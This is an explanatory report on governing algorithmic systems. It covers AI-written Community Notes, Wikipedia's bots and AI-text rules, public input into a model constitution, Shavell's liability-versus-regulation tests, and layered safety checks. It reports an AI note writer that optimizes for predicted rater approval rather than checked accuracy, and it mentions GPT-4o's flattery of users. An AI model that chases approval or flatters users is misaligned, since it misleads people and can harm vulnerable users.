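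Raters seem to prefer AI notes to human ones. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compared 1,614 notes written by the researchers' own program with 1,332 written by people on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Only 13% of the AI notes became public, compared with 18% of the human notes, because the AI notes usually arrived later and attracted fewer ratings.

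The Community Writer drafts several notes, submits those it predicts raters are most likely to approve, and checks early ratings every minute so that it can delete notes that are doing badly. This saves volunteers' time, since the program writes 41% of proposed notes but uses only 22% of ratings. But approval is an imperfect measure of accuracy, and by Goodhart's law it becomes less reliable when a program optimizes for it. Miller and colleagues evaluate the notes by how raters received them, without checking the facts.

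Among posts with a public note, 42% have notes only from AI. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw no need to write an alternative, but some may have given up because the AI was faster. So far there is little sign that AI is driving people away. The R Street Institute found that human output stayed at roughly 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew. Even so, people who once wrote the corrections increasingly choose among corrections written by a company's software.

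### Wikipedia's editors and their software

Wikipedia's volunteers have more control over the software that checks their edits. A program called ClueBot NG, which volunteers built and run, scores new edits and undoes likely vandalism, often within seconds. Its operators set the cut-off so that it wrongly undoes about 0.1% of good edits, but at that setting it misses more than half of all vandalism. A lower cut-off would catch more vandalism but frustrate more well-meaning newcomers. Other volunteers must approve such programs before they run, and an administrator can block one that causes problems.

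The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia's servers, supplies other scoring software. From 2015, its ORES service used examples labelled by volunteers to estimate the probability that an edit was damaging. Editors used the scores to decide which edits to check first. A newer program, Automoderator, can undo edits automatically, but each language edition chooses whether to use it and how readily it does so.

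In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation announced a two-week trial of AI-generated summaries above articles on Wikipedia's mobile site, for readers who opted in. Editors objected that the summaries could contain errors and would damage Wikipedia's reputation for text that people had checked. The Foundation paused the trial almost immediately. The editors had no formal veto, but the Foundation depends on their unpaid work, so it could hardly run the encyclopedia against their wishes.

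Editors of the English edition then restricted AI text themselves. In August 2025 they allowed administrators to delete pages of unreviewed AI text without the usual week of discussion if the signs were obvious, such as references to books that do not exist. In November they adopted a guideline against generating new articles from scratch with a language model. In March 2026 they prohibited using language models to write or rewrite article text, with exceptions for translation and for light copy-editing of an editor's own work. Software cannot reliably enforce these rules because no detector can reliably tell whether a person wrote a sentence, so editors have to look for signs and argue over doubtful cases.

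### Public principles for an AI model

Members of the public can also help write the rules used to train a model. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by having a model criticise and revise its answers according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help draft one in a project called Collective Constitutional AI.

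Participants used Polis, an online tool on which people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis groups people who vote alike, and the researchers favoured statements that every group supported. They scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. If two groups are the same size, and 100% of one and 40% of the other agree, the statement scores 1 × 0.4 = 0.40. If 70% of each group agrees, it scores 0.49, although average support is the same. Like the formula for Community Notes, this measure favours agreement between groups that tend to vote differently.

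About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally well in language and mathematics, and people rated them as similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test of stereotypes covering nine social categories. With only two models to compare, the researchers could not tell which principles caused the difference.

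Participants had no say after they voted, when Anthropic's researchers removed some statements, merged similar ones and rewrote the rest for training. The public constitution did not replace the company's own, although in 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the project, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The company wrote its much longer constitution of January 2026 itself, with comments from outside experts. OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025, asking more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. It changed some of its published guidelines in response, but decided for itself which suggestions to accept.

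### Re-ranking a feed without permission

Outsiders can sometimes change what a system shows without asking its operator. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 American presidential campaign to install a browser extension that intercepted their feed before it appeared on screen. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or anti-democratic attitudes, such as support for political violence, and the extension moved them up or down the feed.

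After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale than people with an unchanged feed, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers compare the effect to about three years of change in American attitudes. Because people were randomly assigned, the ranking probably caused the difference, but the study cannot show whether the effect lasts.

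Such an extension can rank posts in ways that a platform would never offer in its own settings. The researchers wrote this rule and participants only agreed to try it, but a union or a parents' group could in principle write its own. The extension worked only in a desktop browser, though, and many people read X in its phone app. X could also disable such tools by redesigning its site.

### Could these communities govern themselves?

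The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that local people had managed successfully for generations, some for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight conditions that the systems that lasted tended to share. The communities she studied protected resources that people could use up, such as fish and water. The resource most at risk on X and Wikipedia is volunteers' time, but the conditions are still useful for comparing the two platforms.

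| Ostrom's condition | Community Notes | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | Contributors need a verified phone and a good record | Almost anyone can edit, but powerful roles need approval |
| Rules that suit local circumstances | X decides how far its formula varies | Each language edition writes most of its own rules |
| Members can change the rules | No | Yes, for content and conduct |
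| Members can monitor behaviour | Yes, through published notes and ratings | Yes, through the public history of every page |
| Penalties that increase with the offence | Writers of poor notes can lose the right to write | Warnings, then short blocks, then long bans |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | More ratings, but no forum for appeals | Discussion pages and, on larger editions, an elected committee |
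| Outside authorities respect the community's right to organise | Only while X chooses to | Usually, by custom |
| Smaller groups within larger ones | Few | Many, from subject groups to language editions |

Wikipedia satisfies far more of the conditions, which helps to explain how it has avoided the failures that Bowles and others expect in large, varied groups. Collective Constitutional AI and the feed experiment satisfy hardly any, because their participants were temporary samples with no continuing institution. Ostrom drew her conditions from case studies, so meeting them does not guarantee success. Still, a community that cannot change its own rules is in a weak position when its operator's interests change.

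### When the operator takes the power back

The most serious objection to all these arrangements is that the operator can take back the power it gives to communities. *Algorithmic governance* notes that tools meant to increase participation often remain hierarchical. X can change the threshold for notes or close the programme, and contributors could do little except complain or leave. The programme's openness offers only limited protection, because critics could copy the code and score notes themselves but could not make those notes appear under posts on X.

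In 2014, administrators of German Wikipedia tried to disable a new image viewer that many editors disliked. The Wikimedia Foundation responded by creating a software lock called "superprotect", which stopped the administrators from editing the relevant page. After long protests, the Foundation removed the lock in November 2015.

Wikipedia's editors have a stronger bargaining position than X's volunteers because they can take their work with them. Wikipedia's text has a free licence that lets anybody copy it and start a rival encyclopedia. Many Spanish-speaking contributors did this in 2002, partly because they feared that Wikipedia would carry advertising, which it still doesn't. An operator has a reason to listen to a community that can leave with something valuable, even if the community has no formal veto.

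X's volunteers have less leverage, and AI is reducing it further. The company no longer needs people to write most of the notes it displays, but it still needs them to rate notes, because their agreement gives the notes legitimacy. A boycott by raters would therefore hurt X more than a boycott by writers. If X also trusted software to predict those ratings, the volunteers would lose most of their remaining leverage.

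## How to divide the work between the two mechanisms

Different risks need different mixtures of built-in controls and outside pressure. Volunteers on X can correct a misleading post, but no volunteer could stop a driverless car from entering a lane full of road workers. Scholars studied two closely related choices long before algorithms became a concern. Economists asked whether to regulate a dangerous activity in advance or make people pay for the harm afterwards, and political scientists asked whether to inspect officials routinely or wait for complaints.

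### Shavell's four tests

The economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), compares safety rules with liability, under which people who cause harm must compensate their victims. He gives four tests for choosing between them:

1. Who knows more about the risk? If companies do, liability lets them choose precautions that suit their own circumstances. If a public authority does, it can require precautions that companies would not have thought necessary.
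2. Can the company pay? It has no reason to worry about the part of any harm that exceeds its assets.
3. Will anyone sue? Victims may not do so if the harm is hard to trace or spread thinly over many people.
4. What does administration cost? Inspectors cost money every year, whereas liability costs money only when harm occurs.

Liability cases are expensive, however. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly estimates that victims get about half of the money awarded. Victims get about 85% under an American scheme that compensates people injured by vaccines without a lawsuit.

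Shavell's tests for choosing between safety rules and liability also help with the choice between technical and community mechanisms. A built-in control acts before harm occurs, as a safety rule does. Community pressure, like liability, works only if somebody notices the harm and can make the operator care about it. The comparison is imperfect because bad publicity can threaten the future sales of a company that cannot pay damages.

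### Why a vendor may skip a worthwhile test

A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), expresses the second and third tests as a formula. Society wants a company to choose the spending on precautions, x, that minimises

x + p(x) × h

where p(x) is the probability of an accident and h is the harm it would do. The company itself minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

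where q is the chance that victims sue and y is the value of the company's assets.

Suppose a small vendor's hiring screen could do $20 million of harm to applicants. The vendor has $5 million in assets, and there is a 10% chance that anyone would sue over the harm. It therefore has reason to treat the harm as 0.1 × $5 million = $0.5 million, a fortieth of the true figure. A $200,000 test that cut the chance of the harm from 10% to 5% would save applicants $1 million on average but save the vendor only $25,000, so the vendor would skip it.

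Courts can make up for a low chance of a lawsuit by raising damages to h/q, as Shavell explains in his 2008 article. Here that would mean damages of $200 million. But higher damages work only against operators that can pay them, and the vendor could not pay more than $5 million, so its incentive would not change.

AI companies can fail both tests. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) points out that many providers of AI legal services are young companies with limited funds. Their contracts often limit liability, and customers need costly technical expertise to prove fault.

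Insurance can help with the second test. An insurer that can observe a company's precautions will charge careful companies less. If the insurer cannot observe those precautions, full cover makes companies careless. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that if insurers are very good at reducing a particular kind of harm, that is a reason to make AI developers more liable for it. For the third test, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes proposals to presume that an AI system was defective unless its developer proves otherwise. This would help applicants who suspect that a screen has wronged them, but not those who were wronged without suspecting it.

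Safety rules have a different weakness. In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot observe each company's circumstances, so it sets one standard suited to the average risk. Companies that pose little danger then spend too much on precautions, and the most dangerous ones spend too little. It is therefore often best to set the standard somewhat lower than regulation alone would need and use liability to make riskier companies exceed it. This combination has no advantage if liability is too weak to make any company exceed the standard, as it may well be for the hiring vendor. The model also assumes that companies obey the standard, which New York's experience with Local Law 144 gives reason to doubt.

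### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, contrast two ways for the American Congress to supervise government agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress looks for problems on its own initiative, while with a "fire alarm" it relies on affected people and interest groups to report them. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, explains that the prospect of an alarm may be enough to deter an agency from misbehaving. Congress can also make raising an alarm easier for the groups it wants to help.

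People who raise alarms have a stake in the outcome and may exaggerate or lie. Bawn describes work by Lupia and McCubbins on when Congress can believe such people. A report is more credible if it takes effort or money to make, if lying would damage the reputation of the group making it, or if Congress knows that the group wants the same outcome as it does. In algorithmic oversight, a long form or a fee would make each applicant's complaint more credible, but it would also discourage many applicants from complaining.

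There is little evidence on how well alarms work, even in congressional oversight, the setting the theory was designed for. Bellodi notes in *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy* that researchers know little about who raises alarms and which alarms prompt Congress to act.

### Three kinds of harm

Both theories give clearer advice when applied to particular harms. The double charge in the table is an invented example.

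| | A driverless car hits a road worker | A delivery app charges customers twice | A hiring screen wrongly rejects 6% of women and 3% of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Fast and irreversible | Visible and reversible | Hidden and statistical |
| Who knows most about the risk? | The company, though a regulator can compare companies | Customers, once they see their bank statements | Whoever holds the full list of applicants |
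| Can the operator pay? | It can pay damages but cannot undo a death | Yes, by refunding the charge | A large retailer can, but a small vendor may not be able to |
| Will anyone complain or sue? | Almost certainly | Many will complain, but few will sue | Hardly anyone |
| Cheapest effective check | Tests before release and limits on where the car may drive | A complaints page and quick refunds | Routine inspection of a random sample |

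The driverless car shows a limit of Shavell's tests. His model measures harm in money, but damages cannot bring anyone back to life, so liability may be inadequate even when the victim is easy to identify and the company is rich. A company may also underestimate the danger. In an extension of his model, Shavell assumes the regulator has information about the risk that companies lack, so a standard can correct their mistake. A whole fleet can also repeat an error long before a court hears the first case, which is another reason to rely mainly on prevention.

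When a delivery app charges a customer twice, relying on complaints is better than routine inspections. Checking every update to every delivery app would cost far more than the refunds. Customers do not need to sue either, as long as the company has to answer complaints and return the money.

The hiring screen is the hardest of the three cases. Alarms fail because rejected applicants cannot see the difference in error rates, and a built-in control may fail too because engineers may have limited a different measure of fairness. The remaining option is patrols, which need complete records and somebody with the right to inspect them. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) reports that scholars who prefer rules in advance to lawsuits similarly argue that AI harms, like harms to public health, can remain latent for some time.

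A harm may also belong to more than one category. GPT-4o's flattery seemed visible and reversible to most users, but some people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. An operator that classifies a fault by its effect on the typical user may therefore choose the wrong mechanism for the people harmed most.

### What a second layer adds

Most operators will need both mechanisms, since neither prevents every harm. Suppose a system would cause 1,000 harms without controls, and good design prevents 900. If users catch 60% of the other 100 in time to prevent them, 40 remain.

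*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the general rule: if layers fail independently, multiply the probabilities that each will miss. That 2026 work also warns that the result needs correcting where independence fails. Here, design misses 10% of harms and users miss 40%, so the number remaining is

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 40

But if 70 of the 100 harms that get past the design are invisible to users, users catch only 18, which is 60% of the other 30. They then miss 82 of the 100 harms instead of 40, even though they are just as alert as before.

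The example also suggests that money can be better spent on adding a different kind of check than on perfecting the existing one. If the operator made complaining so easy that users caught every visible harm, the 70 invisible harms would still remain. If it instead left the complaints system alone and hired an auditor who caught half of the invisible harms, 47 harms would remain, 12 visible and 35 invisible.

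When there are many layers, it matters a great deal whether they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures of ten such techniques are independent, the chance that all ten fail at once is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, the chance is one in ten, which is worse than using a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

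Software layers often share weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Nogueira and co-authors in which twelve AI models wrote programs to solve 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent. A company that uses one model to write software and another to check it may therefore be less safe than it thinks.

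A good reason to include people outside the company is that they are more likely to notice different things. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends several independent, overlapping layers, some of them outside the AI model itself, but describes layers alone as unlikely to be enough. Outsiders are not automatically independent, because auditors who test only for the engineers' chosen measure of fairness will miss the same problems the engineers do.

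### When one mechanism strengthens the other

Design and users can each change how well the other works, although the layering example treats them as separate. A log gives an auditor something to examine, and engineers can learn from complaints what they forgot to specify or test, as they did with GPT-4o.

Facial analysis errors fell sharply after auditors named the companies responsible, which is the best evidence that outside pressure can improve a technical control. Technical tests can also support community opposition. Amsterdam's own bias tests gave officials a reason to end Smart Check, which welfare recipients had long opposed.

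Cooper, Laufer and colleagues give a broader example in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022). Developers could have dismissed discrimination by their models as an unavoidable statistical error, but researchers and critics demanded that developers correct it, and now expect more of them than before. Whether a fault counts as unavoidable therefore depends partly on what outsiders will accept.

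### When one mechanism weakens the other

A technical fix can also lead people to stop looking for faults. Cooper and colleagues describe a hypothetical system for detecting tumours that its engineers have shown to be 94% accurate. If it examined 10,000 patients, it would make about 600 mistakes, and the engineers could answer each complaint by pointing out that the system was performing as promised. A mathematical guarantee makes it easy to overlook that people decided 94% was good enough, and they should have to defend that decision.

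Audits can have a similar effect. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, considers audits a useful complement to other methods but warns that they have long been used for "regulatory arbitrage", the use of lenient scrutiny to avoid a stricter kind. A high published impact ratio, for example, may reassure applicants in New York more than it should.

Public participation can weaken accountability by spreading the blame. Cooper and colleagues point out that users who help design a system join its many other contributors, so an operator could blame them when the system harms them. Cooper and colleagues also accuse manufacturers of using "the human user as scapegoat", citing accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. X did something similar when it responded to Grok's sexualised images by warning users, although those users had not helped design Grok.

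There is less evidence that the mechanisms weaken each other than that they can help. Cooper and colleagues argue from examples and do not measure how often a guarantee ends an investigation or how often a consultation shifts blame. A more direct test would compare how many complaints outsiders pursued before and after an operator announced a fix, and track whether the fault was gone.

Until such evidence exists, it is reasonable to prefer fixes that give outsiders more information. For example, if a hiring vendor limits the gap between men's and women's pass rates, publishing both rates lets outsiders check the result and object to it, which they couldn't do if the vendor only announced that its screen was now fair.

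### Should the state coordinate?

顾 and 郭 think the main problem is a lack of coordination. Companies, industry associations and governments have published similar ethical principles without agreeing on who should do what. They want government to coordinate the work. It would choose participants, allocate money and set some rules, but it would also collect public feedback and create places where the others could negotiate. They give government this role because it is the most willing of the three and has the most influence over the others.

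They also list reasons why governments fail. Officials lack information about the people and companies they govern, and citizens cannot fully monitor officials. Governments cannot combine conflicting preferences into one that everyone shares, and their interventions encourage companies to lobby for special advantages. A government that coordinates needs less detailed knowledge than one that issues commands, which partly addresses officials' lack of information.

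It does not answer the most serious objection, that the state is often the operator. The officials who turned depositors' health codes red in Zhengzhou already had all the authority a coordinator would need. The Dutch government would have been very unlikely to organise the lawsuit that stopped SyRI, its own welfare fraud system.

### Should everyone involved share accountability?

Cooper and colleagues would make many parties accountable, including those who create data sets and those who develop, sell or operate systems that use models. They draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens to define accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain itself to another and may face penalties. Any such relationship has to settle who is accountable, for what, to whom and in what circumstances. The people harmed could demand explanations, and so could journalists and campaign groups.

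Each party may blame the others. To address this, Cooper and colleagues propose strict liability, under which victims do not have to prove that anyone was at fault. Courts would require the parties best placed to prevent a harm to pay for it.

Strict liability has another advantage for software that operators can cheaply use on millions of people. Shavell explains that under negligence, the more common rule, a company that takes proper care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to limit how much it engages in the activity. Under strict liability, it pays for those accidents too, so it has a reason to consider whether each additional use is worth the harm.

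The main weakness of this position is that strict liability removes only the need to prove fault. It does not help people who never learn of the harm, like most of the retailer's rejected applicants, and the vendor may still be unable to pay.

### Should operators lead?

Operators have the code, the logs and the test results, and can often change a system within hours. In Shavell's model, the main advantage of leaving decisions about precautions to private parties is that they have better information. A regulator that wrote detailed rules for a system it barely understood could require useless safeguards or prohibit good ones.

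But operators may know about a risk and have little reason to reduce it. The small vendor in the earlier example understood the danger and still skipped the test. 顾 and 郭 observe that ethics is the first thing companies give up when competition intensifies. Operators also know more than outsiders partly because companies cite trade secrecy to keep independent auditors from examining their systems.

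There is therefore a strong case for letting operators build and repair controls, but a weak one for letting them decide whether those controls are good enough. In the hiring example, the vendor could design the tests and keep every score and version of the software, while a law required it to open those records to an auditor it had not chosen. Applicants could report their suspicions to the same auditor, who would also check random samples without waiting for complaints. If a government agency ran the screen, the auditor would have to answer to a court or legislature that the agency did not control.
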